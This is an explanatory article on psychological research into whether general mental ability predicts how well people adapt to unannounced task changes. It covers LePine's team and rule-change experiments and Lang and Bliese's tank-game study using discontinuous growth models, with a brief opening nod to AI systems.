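# Does intelligence predict how well people, and AI systems, adapt when a task changes unexpectedly?

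## How researchers test adaptation to an unexpected change

Industrial and organizational psychology is the study of people at work, and much of it concerns how employers can predict which applicants will do a job well. Tests of general mental ability are among the oldest methods. Researchers long assumed that performance was stable, so a test that predicted it well at hiring would continue to do so. But if performance shifts over time, a trait that matters at first may lose its predictive value, as Walkowiak (2020) points out in *Dynamic performance*. Employers replace software, merge with other firms and rewrite procedures, and since about 1990 a growing number of psychologists have studied who adapts well to such changes. A similar question now arises for AI systems, which companies choose partly by benchmark scores (results on a fixed set of test tasks) and then use where rules, tools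 and data keep changing. For people, psychologists have experimental evidence, but they disagree about what it shows.

### General mental ability and validity

General mental ability (GMA), also called general cognitive ability or general intelligence, is what diverse cognitive tests measure in common. People who do well on a vocabulary test, for example, also tend to do well at mental arithmetic and at spotting patterns. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, use a definition by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought, and learning quickly and from experience. Their example tests are the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a set of verbal and non-verbal tasks that yields an IQ, and Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the piece that completes a pattern. A score on either test shows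 how a person did compared with other people.

Although intelligence is defined to include learning from experience, researchers still have to test whether intelligence scores predict how well people adapt. Psychologists report the result as a validity, which is the correlation between a predictor, such as a test score, and later performance. A validity of 0 means the test is useless as a predictor, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

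A validity of .30 is easy to misjudge. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the test, which is roughly the top sixth, can be expected to perform .30 of a standard deviation above average on the job. Squaring .30 gives .09, so statisticians say that the test accounts for 9 percent of the variance in performance, which sounds like very little. The correlation can also be expressed as a probability. The statistics article *Probability-of-Superiority SEM (PS-SEM)* gives the example that if the heights of fathers and sons correlate at .40, a father of above-average height has a 63.1 percent chance of having a son of above-average height. The formula is one half plus arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation and both measures follow a bell curve. For .30 it gives about 60 percent, so about 60 of every 100 people who score above average on the test will perform above average,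 compared with 50 if the test did not predict performance.

Zhang (2018), in *Utility of Alternative Effect Size Statistics*, showed 172 American adults how well a college entrance exam predicts grades (the correlation was .295). Those who saw this as a chart or a probability rated the exam as more useful than those who saw the correlation or its square, though the underlying data were the same.

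For years, psychologists quoted a correlation of .51 between intelligence test scores and job performance, from a summary that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why they think it is too high. When an employer hires by test score, the people hired differ less in ability than the applicants did. This narrowing, known as range restriction, lowers the correlation, so researchers correct it upwards. Earlier summaries took a large correction from studies that tested applicants and applied it to studies that tested existing staff, which made up about 80 percent of all studies and where the narrowing is usually slight. Without the overcorrection, and with some newer data, Sackett and colleagues arrived at .31. A later meta-analysis, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), pooled 153 samples from this century,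 40,740 people in all, and found a correlation of .16 before corrections and .22 after them. The corrected correlation varied between settings, with a standard deviation of .11, so an employer could reasonably expect anything from about .08 to .36.

These numbers all describe overall job performance and don't separate the weeks before a change from the weeks after it. Ability may matter more after a change, because it has long been a very strong predictor of performance in training and education, and a worker whose job has just changed is in effect back in training. However, Sackett and colleagues note that nobody has yet rechecked the training figures for the same overcorrection.

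### Adaptive performance

Adaptive performance is how well someone performs in response to changed task demands, which Jundt, Shoss and Huang (2015) describe as "new or altered" in *Individual adaptive performance in organizations*. The usual classification comes from Pulakos, Arad and colleagues (2000), in *Adaptability in the workplace*. They sorted the behavior in more than 1,000 critical incidents (short accounts of how a worker handled a particular situation) from 21 jobs into types, then checked the result with a questionnaire in 24 jobs. Their eight dimensions are solving problems creatively; dealing with uncertain or unpredictable situations; learning new tasks, technologies and procedures; adapting to other people; adapting to other cultures; adapting to physical conditions; handling stress; and handling emergencies.

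The experiments on ability and change cover two of these, handling unpredictable situations and learning new tasks, technologies and procedures. The other six may work quite differently. Someone who adjusts easily to a foreign office may still struggle with a new claims system, so a finding about one kind of adaptation is weak evidence about another.

Walkowiak uses "adaptability" for a characteristic of the person and "adaptive performance" for the person's behavior. *Adaptability and Inventiveness* (2015), by a committee of the US National Research Council, also separates the trait from the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Without this distinction the reasoning is circular, because researchers call people adaptable for having coped and then explain the coping by their adaptability. GMA and personality measures are predictors here, and the outcome is a score on a task.

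Researchers can, to some extent, get such a score in the field. Pulakos, Schmitt and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting adaptive performance*, had supervisors rate 739 military personnel, and the ratings supported the eight dimensions. But a supervisor's rating covers a long period, during which different people meet different changes at different times. Real changes also tend to happen together. Walkowiak, writing about air traffic control, describes the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, on July 1, 2002, which killed all 71 people aboard. The controller was working alone, against the regulations. A delayed flight was coming in to land at a nearby airport, and because of maintenance he was using a fallback radar system that lacked the normal optical collision warning. Nobody can work out from a case like this how much each departure from routine contributed, or whether another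 controller would have caught the danger.

### A task-change experiment, step by step

The task-change experiment avoids this problem by giving everyone the same change at the same moment. Participants learn a task, the experimenter alters it without warning, and a computer records their performance before and after the change. Suppose an insurance company tries this with its trainee claims clerks.

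1. The trainees take a test of general mental ability.
2. They practice. Claims appear on a screen one at a time, each with the amount, the age of the policy and the number of earlier claims, and the trainee must pay the claim, refuse it, ask for documents or pass it to an investigator. After every decision the screen shows whether it was right. Nobody explains the rule, which in the morning depends mostly on the amount; the trainees have to work it out. They handle 100 claims before lunch, in four blocks of 25.
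3. At midday the company changes the rule so that the age of the policy counts for most. It makes no announcement and the screen looks exactly as before.
4. The trainees handle another 100 claims, again with feedback.
5. The analyst relates each trainee's ability score to the course of his or her results.

In the fourth step, a trainee has to do more than learn a new rule. Jundt (2009), in *Adaptability from a Process Perspective*, divides the process into detecting that something has changed, diagnosing the change, and finding a strategy that fits. A clerk who blames the run of errors on bad luck has not yet detected the change. The company doesn't announce the change at midday because the afternoon would then measure how well people follow a new instruction, not how well they adapt to an unexpected change. The design therefore resembles some changes at work better than others, since employers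 normally announce new software but customers don't announce that they will start to behave differently.

Analysts can carry out the fifth step in several ways, and the choice matters a great deal to the dispute. One way is to correlate ability with performance before the change and again after it, then compare the two correlations. Another is to fit a discontinuous growth model, which gives each person's scores a line that can jump and change slope at midday.

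### Kinds of change

The midday switch in the claims office changes the decision rules, so the same information on the screen now calls for different answers. A trainee who learned the morning's rule thoroughly now has a habit that produces errors. Experimenters can instead make the task more complex, for instance by adding three more details to every claim or having trainees handle several claims at once. What trainees learned in the morning is then still correct but no longer enough. Experimenters can also keep the rule and change the tools or procedures, for instance by having trainees use a new program or check the policy before opening the claim instead of after.

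Jundt compared three kinds of change, based on Robert Wood's 1986 taxonomy of task complexity, in a radar simulation with 283 participants. Roughly a third of them faced each kind. In one group the task only became more difficult, and Jundt looked at whether participants put in more effort. In another, a component change introduced new cues that participants had to learn to read. In the third, a coordinative change required them to set different priorities among their actions. On the whole, people who noticed the change, learned what was relevant to it and altered their approach accordingly did better afterwards. These links did not hold consistently across the three kinds of change, though, which is a reason not to treat adaptation to change as a single skill. An ability that helps people take in extra cues could be no help, or even a hindrance, when they have to drop a rule that used to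 work.

### Who does best, who loses most, who relearns fastest

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from confusing three questions about the same scores. Two invented trainees from the claims office show how the questions differ. Ana scored high on the ability test and Ben scored low. The table shows how many of the 25 decisions in each block each trainee got right.

| | Morning blocks | Afternoon blocks |
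|---|---|---|
| Ana (high ability score) | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 14, 15, 16, 17 |
| Ben (low ability score) | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10, 12, 14, 16 |

Ana performs best after the change, averaging 15.5 against Ben's 13. This average is the post-change level, and it does not depend on how anyone performed in the morning.

Ana also loses more than Ben at the change, which counts against her. From the last score before midday, she falls from 18 to 14, a loss of four, and Ben falls from 12 to 10, a loss of two. Researchers can also measure the loss from the projected learning line, which gives the score each would have reached had the morning's progress continued. Ana was gaining two per block and was on course for 20, so by this measure she loses six. Ben was on course for 13 and loses three. Nobody observed an afternoon without a change, so the projection is only as good as the assumption that the morning's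 pace would have lasted.

Relearning is measured by slope, and Ben relearns faster than Ana. He gains two correct decisions per block in the afternoon, while she gains one. The difference is larger when each is compared with their own morning rate, since Ben's rate has doubled and Ana's has halved.

Whether Ana or Ben adapted better depends on the measure. A company that wants the afternoon's claims decided correctly should prefer Ana, because even in the first block after lunch, her worst of the afternoon, she gets 14 right and Ben gets 10. Ben's results dropped less, so a company that chose on that basis would get steadier but poorer work. He was steadier partly because he got fewer claims right before the change. With four options, a clerk who guessed all morning would get about six claims in 25 right, and a change of rule could hardly lower that score. A summary could truthfully report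 that Ana "performed better after the change" or that Ben "was less disrupted by it", but a reader who saw only one of these statements would get the wrong idea of the other trainee.

Psychologists have reached three positions from real data. *Adaptability to changing task contexts* (LePine, Colquitt and Erez, 2000) found that ability matters more after an unannounced change than before it. *General mental ability and two types of adaptation to unforeseen change* (Lang and Bliese, 2009) found that people of higher ability lose more performance at the moment of change, but found no sign that ability affects how well people relearn. Others accept that the measured loss is larger for able people but argue that it doesn't mean they adapt badly.

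## The view that ability matters more after the change

According to the flexibility hypothesis, which John Hunter and Frank Schmidt argued for in 1996, people with high general mental ability cope better with change because they have spare mental capacity. They can use it to notice that an old rule has stopped working, infer a new one and apply it. If so, ability test scores should predict performance better after an unexpected change than before it.

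### Why spare capacity should help

Jeffery LePine gave the most detailed reasoning for this view in his doctoral dissertation, *An Integrative Model of Team Adaptation* (1998). According to LePine, people who have practiced a task rely on procedural knowledge, a stored sequence of steps that they carry out with little conscious thought. An experienced claims clerk, for example, refuses a large claim without working out why. If the rule changes, the stored sequence gives wrong answers, and the clerk has to fall back on declarative knowledge, the facts and rules that a person can state and reason with. This reasoning uses working memory, the small amount of information that a person can hold and use at one moment. Memory span correlates at about .60 to .80 with scores on tests of general mental ability, so LePine treats ability as a measure of working memory capacity.

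After the midday switch in the claims office, a clerk has to remember that her last few refusals were wrong, look for something they had in common, guess that the age of the policy matters, and test that guess on new claims while still deciding each one in time. A clerk with less spare capacity will lose track of some of this and may never form a guess.

Older research makes this view plausible. Reviews of employment studies show that ability predicts performance better in complex jobs than in simple ones, and experiments on skill learning show that ability matters most early on, before a task becomes routine. Both findings should apply to a worker whose job has just changed.

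LePine also saw how the argument could fail. Ability is only useful to people who realize that they need it. Able teams succeed more, so they may become more confident in their routines and overlook signs that something has changed. He wrote that he could find no support in the literature for the common-sense idea that teams with more intelligent members are more alert to changes around them. He therefore expected ability to help most when something forced people to think, such as a difficult goal, clear feedback or an abrupt failure. The claim that able people notice changes sooner had much less support than the claim that they reason better once they have noticed.

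### The experiment with changing rules

*Adaptability to changing task contexts*, which LePine published with Jason Colquitt and Amir Erez in 2000, tested the prediction on individuals. In a three-hour computer simulation, 73 undergraduates judged how serious 75 simulated threats were, combining nine cues for each judgment. The experimenters changed the rules that determined the correct answer after the 25th problem and again after the 50th, without telling the participants. The researchers had also measured two personality traits, openness to experience and conscientiousness. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and a willingness to try alternatives, and conscientiousness covers being careful, organized and hard-working.

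Before the first change, only ability explained any of the differences in how well people made decisions. Afterwards its effect was significantly stronger, as the flexibility hypothesis predicts, and both personality traits began to matter. Open people made better decisions, as the researchers had expected, but conscientious people unexpectedly made worse ones.

Conscientiousness usually goes with good job performance, so the researchers looked at its parts. The harm came from the traits that make up dependability, which are order, dutifulness and deliberation (thinking carefully before acting), and not from competence, achievement striving or self-discipline, which the researchers grouped as volition. One plausible explanation is that dutiful people keep following a rule they were taught after it has stopped working. The experiment did not test that explanation directly, and the researchers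 divided the trait only after the overall result had surprised them.

Still, the result is a reason to measure narrow personality traits separately, because a single conscientiousness score combines traits that may work against each other when rules change. The National Research Council committee on military selection similarly recommended research on narrow personality measures as predictors of adaptive behavior.

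A later experiment reproduced only part of the pattern. Rayne (2010), in *Individual Adaptation*, trained 69 students on a different simulation and varied their workload. Ability predicted performance across workload levels, openness did not, and the effect of ability depended on how conscientious the person was. However, changing the workload didn't change the rules, so the students had no outdated habit to drop. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether dutiful people cling to old rules.

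### Teams that lost a communication link

LePine also studied teams of three, in his 1998 dissertation and in two later papers. Each team monitored an airspace and rated every aircraft that entered it on a seven-point scale, from ignoring it to preparing to defend against it. The members, called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, sat at separate computers. Each specialized in three of the nine pieces of information about an aircraft but could not measure all three alone. For example, Charlie needed to know how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending, which only Bravo could measure.

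The unexpected change was that the link between Bravo and Charlie failed. Bravo could still select the command to send the value, but the value no longer arrived. Bravo and Charlie could not send each other typed messages either, so the team had to find another route. Charlie first had to tell someone that the value was missing, and Bravo then had to send it to Alpha, who typed it out for Charlie. LePine calls the shift to a workable new arrangement "role structure adaptation."

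Teams that knew the detour made much more accurate decisions. In a pilot study for the dissertation, LePine taught five teams the detour in advance and left fifteen to discover it. Over the first eleven decisions after the link failed, the trained teams were off by an average of 0.69 points on the seven-point scale, and the untrained teams by 2.00. Twelve of the fifteen untrained teams got the number to Charlie, after eleven decisions on average. In the main experiment, only 75 of 141 teams settled into a new arrangement.

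*Team adaptation and postchange performance* (LePine, 2003) studied 73 teams that went through an abrupt failure. Teams performed better afterwards if their members had higher ability, were more open and were more eager to achieve. Dependability again hurt performance, although it and achievement striving are both parts of conscientiousness. None of these traits explained how well teams had done before the failure. The statistical analysis indicated that the traits worked through role structure adaptation, so abler teams did better afterwards largely because they reorganized more effectively.

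This result extends the 2000 finding to another kind of change. The students in 2000 had to replace a decision rule, whereas the teams could keep every rule but had to repair a procedure. Ability helped in both cases, which makes the hypothesis more credible. However, *Team Adaptation in Context* (2017), a review that pooled many team studies, argues that what helps a team adapt depends on the kind of change.

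In *Adaptation of Teams in Response to Unforeseen Change* (2005), LePine made the failure gradual. For 64 teams, the link began dropping messages at decision 44 and dropped them more and more often until it was dead after decision 63. LePine then recorded whether each team was using a detour on each of the last 20 decisions. The estimated probability that a team was using one rose from 28 percent at the start of those decisions to about 52 percent by the tenth.

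LePine gave team members the Wonderlic, a 50-question test of general mental ability, and averaged each team's scores. Each extra point in a team's average raised by about 24 percent the odds that it was already using a detour when the link went dead (coefficient .213, standard error .086). After that, ability had no detectable effect on how quickly the remaining teams caught up (.003, standard error .004). So the abler teams gained their advantage while the link was still failing and it was unclear whether the fault would last.

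LePine attributes the benefit of ability to the extra information people must process to "unlearn and relearn" the task. If that is how it worked here, abler teams might have spent more of their messages analyzing the problem. Two doctoral students rated the messages, and members' ability was unrelated to how much their team discussed causes and possible solutions during the failure (a standardized coefficient of −.02, where 0 means no relation). Teams that had more of this discussion were more likely to find a detour. Able members may have reasoned silently, or needed fewer messages to reach the same answer. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, so how ability helps teams adapt remains a conjecture.

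LePine's 2005 experiment also gave some teams a difficult goal, about one standard deviation above the average of the pilot teams, and others an easy goal, about one standard deviation below it. Difficult goals made no difference on their own, and they did not change the effect of ability. Their effect depended on why members wanted to do well. People with a strong performance orientation want others to judge them competent and are anxious to avoid looking incompetent. In teams of such people, the probability of having found a detour when the link died was 23 percent with an easy goal and 3 percent with a difficult one. People with a strong learning orientation want to master something new. By the tenth decision, teams of such people were 1.66 times as likely to have adapted with a difficult goal as with an easy one. Teams low in learning orientation were about a third as likely to have adapted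 with a difficult goal as with an easy one.

The messages suggest a reason. Teams with difficult goals and a strong performance orientation communicated in a worse tone during the failure and did less analysis and planning. Across all teams, those that spent the failure period discussing their progress toward the target were less likely to adapt. These discussions helped once the fault had settled, presumably because teams could then tell from the score whether a new arrangement was working.

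The percentages come from a model fitted to 64 teams, and few of those teams can have had any particular combination of goal and outlook, so the size of the contrasts is very uncertain. Another reason for caution is that in the dissertation, ability was more strongly related to adaptation when goals were easy, the opposite of what LePine had predicted, while in the 2005 analysis the goal made no difference to the effect of ability.

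### Lang's objection

Jonas Lang, who developed the rival account with Paul Bliese, has questioned the 2000 experiment because participants' average performance rose after the change. If the new rules had disrupted their performance, one would expect it to fall, at least for a time. The rise suggests that many participants were still learning the basic task, and perhaps that the new rules were no harder than the old ones. The growing effect of ability might then come from ordinary learning that would have happened without any change.

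The morning in the claims office shows how this could happen. Ana's lead over Ben grew from three claims in the first block to six in the fourth only because she was learning faster. If the company had left the rule alone and both had kept improving at the same rate, her lead would have been seven in the first block after lunch. An analyst who compared the early morning with the afternoon would conclude that ability "matters more after the change" even if the rule had never changed.

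LePine and his colleagues have a partial answer. The skill-learning research behind the flexibility hypothesis shows that ability usually matters less as people practice, because the task becomes routine. If so, another 50 problems under the same rules should have weakened the effect of ability, but in the experiment, where the rules changed, the effect grew. That argument applies only to tasks that become routine, though, and judging threats from nine cues may not become routine within 25 problems. The result for dependability is harder to explain as ordinary learning, because it is not obvious why orderly, dutiful people should get worse at a task just from doing more of it. It is much easier to see why they would do worse when the rules change without their being told.

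The experiment cannot separate adaptation from continued learning because all 73 students went through both changes. If half had instead worked through all 75 problems under the original rules, the researchers could have checked whether the effect of ability grew in that comparison group too.

Part of the objection does not apply to the 2005 team experiment, because average accuracy did drop there, from 6.18 before the link began to fail to 5.25 afterwards (higher is better). The correlation between team ability and accuracy rose from .24 to .36, as the flexibility hypothesis predicts. With only 64 teams, though, a standard test comparing the two correlations gives a *p*-value of about .37. If the true correlations were equal, a gap at least this large would appear in more than a third of such experiments.

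The comparison supports the hypothesis more strongly in points than in correlations. Teams differed about twice as much in accuracy after the failure as before it, so a similar correlation means a larger gap in scores. LePine's published averages and correlations imply that a team one standard deviation above the mean in ability lost about 0.7 points, while a team one standard deviation below it lost about 1.2. Lang and Bliese found the reverse, a larger immediate loss among abler individuals. The two results do not directly conflict, because the team figures compare average accuracy before the link began to fail with average accuracy afterwards, and the link took 20 decisions to fail completely. Abler teams could have had a brief, sharp drop and recovered in that time.

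### Small samples of students

All of these experiments are small. If ability and performance correlated at .30 in a sample of 73, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about .08 and .50. When planning his dissertation, LePine calculated that he needed at least 90 teams for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .25, but the 2003 and 2005 papers have 73 and 64 teams, respectively.

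Those two papers may not be independent of each other or of the dissertation. All three use the same airspace task and the same broken link. The dissertation had both abrupt and gradual failures, while the 2003 paper covers abrupt ones and the 2005 paper gradual ones. The two papers have 137 teams in total, close to the dissertation's 141. They therefore probably report largely the same teams as the dissertation. The abrupt and gradual groups would still be separate, but they would come from one laboratory and one round of data collection, which is weaker support than two studies by different researchers.

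The changes were also less of a surprise than they sound. Before the dissertation experiment began, LePine told participants that there might be some communications jamming and to do their best to work around it, since people who suspected a computer fault might have stopped trying. But the warning also made the change easier to notice, and the case that ability helps people adapt is weakest for noticing. Even with the warning, teams adapted less often when the link failed gradually than when it failed all at once. Bad data at work often arrives a little at a time, so a worker may get no clear signal that anything has gone wrong.

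Universities select partly on ability, so studies of students cover a restricted range of it and could understate its effect. Laboratory studies may also overstate the effect, because a student who has followed a rule for 25 problems has little to unlearn, whereas a clerk who has followed one for ten years may have a great deal. LePine replied to a similar concern that he was more interested in whether ability had an effect, and in which direction, than in how large it was. His participants could win up to $60 per team and were visibly upset when they did badly, so they were trying.

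A study of 739 military personnel by Pulakos and colleagues gives this view limited support. Ability helped predict how well supervisors thought the personnel adapted. But the ratings were not tied to a particular change, so they cannot show that ability became more important after one.

The experiments support a claim about performance after a change more firmly than a claim about adaptation. People and teams with higher ability scores did better than those with lower scores after the rules changed or the link broke. This finding is much more useful to an employer who cares mainly about later work than to a hospital or a control room, where most of the harm may happen in the first minutes after a change. A hospital needs to know how much each person's performance drops at the moment of change, and an average over the next 25 problems hides that drop.

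## The view that able people lose more when the task changes

Lang had people play a computer game that changed without warning, and reported the results in his 2007 doctoral dissertation and in a 2009 journal article with Bliese. Abler players lost more at the change, although they still scored higher afterwards. One explanation is that able people build up more skill while they practice, and that much of this skill works only while the task stays the same.

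### Why skill might be fragile

The fragile-skill argument concerns what people learned before a task changed, whereas the flexibility hypothesis concerns the mental capacity they have to spare when it changes. By the fourth morning block in the claims office, Ana may have worked out that she can pay any claim below a certain amount unless the customer has claimed twice before, and she applies this rule without having to think about it. Her routine makes her quick and accurate until the rule changes at midday, when it starts to produce errors. Ben, who never worked out anything so exact, asks for documents whenever he is unsure, which is sometimes the right decision under either rule. Ana therefore loses a routine that gave her several more correct decisions per block, while Ben loses very little.

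The best-known evidence that skill can be this specific comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master put about 16 pieces back correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better. The master's advantage came from recognizing groups of pieces that occur in real games, and random boards contain few of them. Fernand Gobet and Simon later found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, so a little of the skill carries over.

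Research on teaching supports the same view. The educational psychologist David Berliner described experienced teachers who had to give a lesson in a laboratory classroom to pupils they had never met. They were unhappy with how they taught. Much of what made them good depended on knowing their pupils and on classroom routines they had built up over months, and they had neither in the laboratory. This is weaker evidence than the chess result, because a good teacher's unhappiness with a lesson partly reflects her high standards.

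Both lines of research compare people with different amounts of experience. Lang and Bliese compared people who had practiced for the same time but differed in ability, so the chess result applies to their study only if able people gain more specialized skill from the same few hours of practice. That is plausible, since ability predicts success in training, but it is a separate claim. The chess master also did no worse than the beginner on the random boards. If able people resemble chess masters, their lead should shrink when the task changes, but they should not fall behind.

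Success may also make people overconfident. Ana has been right on 18 of her last 25 claims, so she may attribute her first few errors after lunch to odd cases and carry on as before. LePine had the same worry about able teams. *General Mental Ability and Goal Type as Antecedents of Recurrent Adaptive Task* uses the related idea of choking, or performing worse than expected, and proposes that the link between ability and adaptive performance depends on the type of goal people pursue.

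However, past success also makes a change easier to detect. If Ana normally gets 7 claims in 25 wrong, her chance of getting four in a row wrong through bad luck is about 1 in 160. For Ben, who gets 13 in 25 wrong, it is about 1 in 14. Four straight errors are therefore much stronger evidence of a change for Ana than for Ben. She will be slower than Ben to notice the change only if she trusts her record so much that she dismisses this evidence. Some people do this, but nothing in the argument explains why able people should be especially prone to it.

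Another reason to expect able people to lose more is that practice on one task usually helps with a similar task, and less able people gain proportionally more from this carryover. Part of what people learn in practice may be general, such as the habit of reading every field on the screen before deciding. Ana probably did this from the first claim, so the morning taught her mainly the details of the rule. Ben learned the habit during the morning and still has it in the afternoon.

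An experimenter could distinguish between some of these explanations by announcing the change to half of the trainees. If Ana's loss comes from overconfidence, the announcement should remove most of it, because she will stop trusting the old rule at once. If it comes from an obsolete routine, the announcement will help much less, because she will still have to find the new rule. Lang and Bliese studied the more basic question of how much people lose at the change, whatever the cause.

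### The discontinuous growth model

To measure the loss, Lang and Bliese used a discontinuous growth model. An ordinary growth model fits a straight line through a person's repeated scores, with a starting height and a slope. In the discontinuous version, the line can break at a known moment. *Modeling Discontinuous Change (Ch 6 of ALDA)*, a guide to a chapter in a statistics textbook, lists several ways in which this can happen: the line can jump to a new height and keep its slope, keep its height and take a new slope, or do both at once. Lang and Bliese allowed both, using this equation:

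*Y* = *b*0 + *b*1·SA + *b*2·TA + *b*3·RA

*Y* is a person's score on one trial, or round, of the task. SA (skill acquisition), TA (transition adaptation) and RA (reacquisition adaptation) are counters that mark where in the experiment the trial falls. The researcher chooses their values in advance. The four *b* values are coefficients, which the computer estimates from the scores. With six trials and a change after the third, the counters have the following values.

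| Trial | SA | TA | RA | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *b*0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | *b*0 + *b*1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | *b*0 + 2*b*1 |
| 4 (first after the change) | 3 | 1 | 0 | *b*0 + 3*b*1 + *b*2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | *b*0 + 4*b*1 + *b*2 + *b*3 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | *b*0 + 5*b*1 + *b*2 + 2*b*3 |

All three counters are zero on the first trial, so *b*0 is the predicted score on that trial. Lang and Bliese call it basal task performance. The coefficient *b*1, skill acquisition, is the number of points a person gains per trial before the change.

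Transition adaptation, *b*2, is the immediate shift in performance when the task changes. The SA counter keeps increasing after the change and stands at 3 on trial 4, so the model projects a score for that trial that includes one more trial of learning at the old rate. *b*2 is the model's estimate of the person's actual score on trial 4 minus this projected score. Someone who was gaining six points a trial and then scores the same on trial 4 as on trial 3 has a transition coefficient of −6, although her score has not fallen.

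Reacquisition adaptation, *b*3, is the rate of learning after the change minus the rate before it, *b*1. A person who gained six points a trial before the change and two afterwards has a *b*3 of −4, even though her score is still rising. A *b*3 of zero would mean that she is learning as fast as before, which would be a good result after a serious disruption.

Researchers can choose other counters. If SA stopped at 2, *b*2 would measure the fall from the last score, and *b*3 would be the rate of learning after the change rather than a comparison with the old rate. Bliese and Lang later wrote a methods article about such choices, *Understanding Relative and Absolute Change in Discontinuous Growth Models*. The predicted scores would be the same under either coding, but a reader who sees only the coefficients could mistake a slower gain for a fall.

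To study ability, Lang and Bliese let each of the four coefficients vary with GMA. Transition adaptation became an average value plus a second number multiplied by the person's GMA, measured in standard deviations from the mean. If the second number is negative, people with higher ability lose more when the task changes. The other three coefficients work the same way: the starting score, the rate of learning before the change and the change in that rate. *Adaptive Performance, Cognitive Ability and the Moderating Effect of Task Characteristics*, by other researchers, uses the same four components and proposes to relate each one to basic cognitive processes such as simple reaction time.

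### The tank game

In Lang's experiment, 184 participants commanded a tank in a computer game. They fought one opponent for three trials. Then, without warning, they faced three opponents on a larger map for three more trials.

Part of the data is public. R Documentation's *Tank data from Bliese and Lang (2016)* describes a file, supplied with a package for the statistics program R, that holds 12 scores for each of 184 participants, with the change after the sixth. This matches the dissertation's six trials if each trial combined two scores. Conscientiousness is the only characteristic of the players in the file, so readers can use it to check how the average player reacted to the change, but not whether ability made a difference.

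Lang's dissertation gives the following estimates. The middle column is the coefficient for a person of average ability, and the right-hand column is how much that coefficient changes with each additional standard deviation of GMA.

| Component | Average ability | Change per standard deviation of GMA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score (*b*0) | −4.68 | +5.61 |
| Skill acquisition (*b*1) | +6.38 | +0.80, not significant |
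| Transition adaptation (*b*2) | −8.93 | −4.06, *p* = .006 |
| Reacquisition adaptation (*b*3) | −4.49 | −0.54, not significant |

The average player started with a score below zero, which the game allowed. Players gained about six points a trial, but on trial 4 they scored about nine points less than they would have at that rate. After that they improved by just under two points a trial (6.38 − 4.49 = 1.89), less than a third of the earlier rate.

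A player one standard deviation above the mean in ability scored 5.61 points more on the first trial than a player of average ability. When the task changed, the abler player lost 4.06 points more, measured against the scores projected from learning before the change. The *p*-value of .006 implies a margin of error of about 2.9 points, so the true extra loss could plausibly be between 1.2 and 7 points. The experiment is good evidence that abler players lost more in this game, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much more.

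### The able players' scores before and after

The coefficients are easier to judge when converted to predicted scores. For a player one standard deviation above the mean, the starting score is −4.68 + 5.61 = 0.93, the gain per trial is 6.38 + 0.80 = 7.18, and the transition coefficient is −8.93 − 4.06 = −12.99. The predicted score is therefore 0.93 + 2 × 7.18 = 15.3 on trial 3 and 0.93 + 3 × 7.18 − 12.99 = 9.5 on trial 4. For a player one standard deviation below the mean, the second number in each of the first three sums changes sign, so the starting score is −10.29, the gain per trial is 5.58, and the transition coefficient is −4.87. The same arithmetic gives the scores on all six trials for both players.

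| Trial | One standard deviation above the mean | Average ability | One standard deviation below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −4.7 | −10.3 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 1.7 | −4.7 |
| 3 | 15.3 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 4, projected from the earlier trials | 22.5 | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| 4, after the change | 9.5 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 4.8 |

The able player loses more by either measure. Compared with their last scores before the change, she falls by 5.8 points, while the less able player rises by 0.7. Compared with their projected learning lines, she loses 13.0 points and he loses 4.9. Her lead shrinks from 14.4 points just before the change to 7.9 just after it, but she is still far ahead. Her worst score after the change is 9.5, and he reaches only 4.8 by the end of the experiment.

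These predictions include the two ability effects that were not significant. Leaving them out makes little difference. The able player then falls from 13.7 to 7.1, and the less able one rises from 2.5 to 4.0.

A manager should still choose the able player, but the size of her loss matters when he plans ahead. If he staffs a shift based on last week's results and the procedures change overnight, his plan will be most wrong about the people he was relying on most. He should expect them to remain the best on the team but allow for a drop in their output. In the tank game, the able player had not quite recovered three trials later.

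In LePine's *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, the effect of ability on decisions grew after the rules changed. Lang's estimates allow a similar comparison, using the average score in the three trials before the change and the three after it. Each standard deviation of GMA went with a score about 6.4 points higher before the change and about 4.2 points higher after it. Ability still helped, but by less, which is the reverse of what the flexibility hypothesis predicts. The correlations could show a different pattern, because they also depend on how widely scores were spread in each half. The two experiments addressed similar questions but produced different results, so using one method of analysis for both would not settle the dispute.

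Lang's tank game avoids the objection he raised against the experiment with 73 students, whose average performance rose after the rules changed. In the tank game, the average player's score fell from 8.1 to 5.5 although players had been improving quickly, so the change clearly disrupted them. But part of the fall must come from the game getting harder, since a player who carried over everything she had learned would probably still score less against three tanks than against one. All 184 players met the same change, so the model cannot separate the effect of a harder game from a failure to adapt. A group that fought three tanks from the first trial would have shown how hard that version was for people with no old habits.

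Which explanations of fragile skill are plausible also depends on the kind of change. The claims office changed its rule without changing the screen, but a player who suddenly faces three tanks instead of one can see that the game has changed, so slow detection can explain little of the able players' loss. Overconfidence could still have hurt them if they kept using tactics that had worked in a duel. Overly specialized routines could also have hurt them, such as turning to face one enemy and ignoring the rest of the map. A researcher could not tell from the scores which of these happened and would need a move-by-move record of play.

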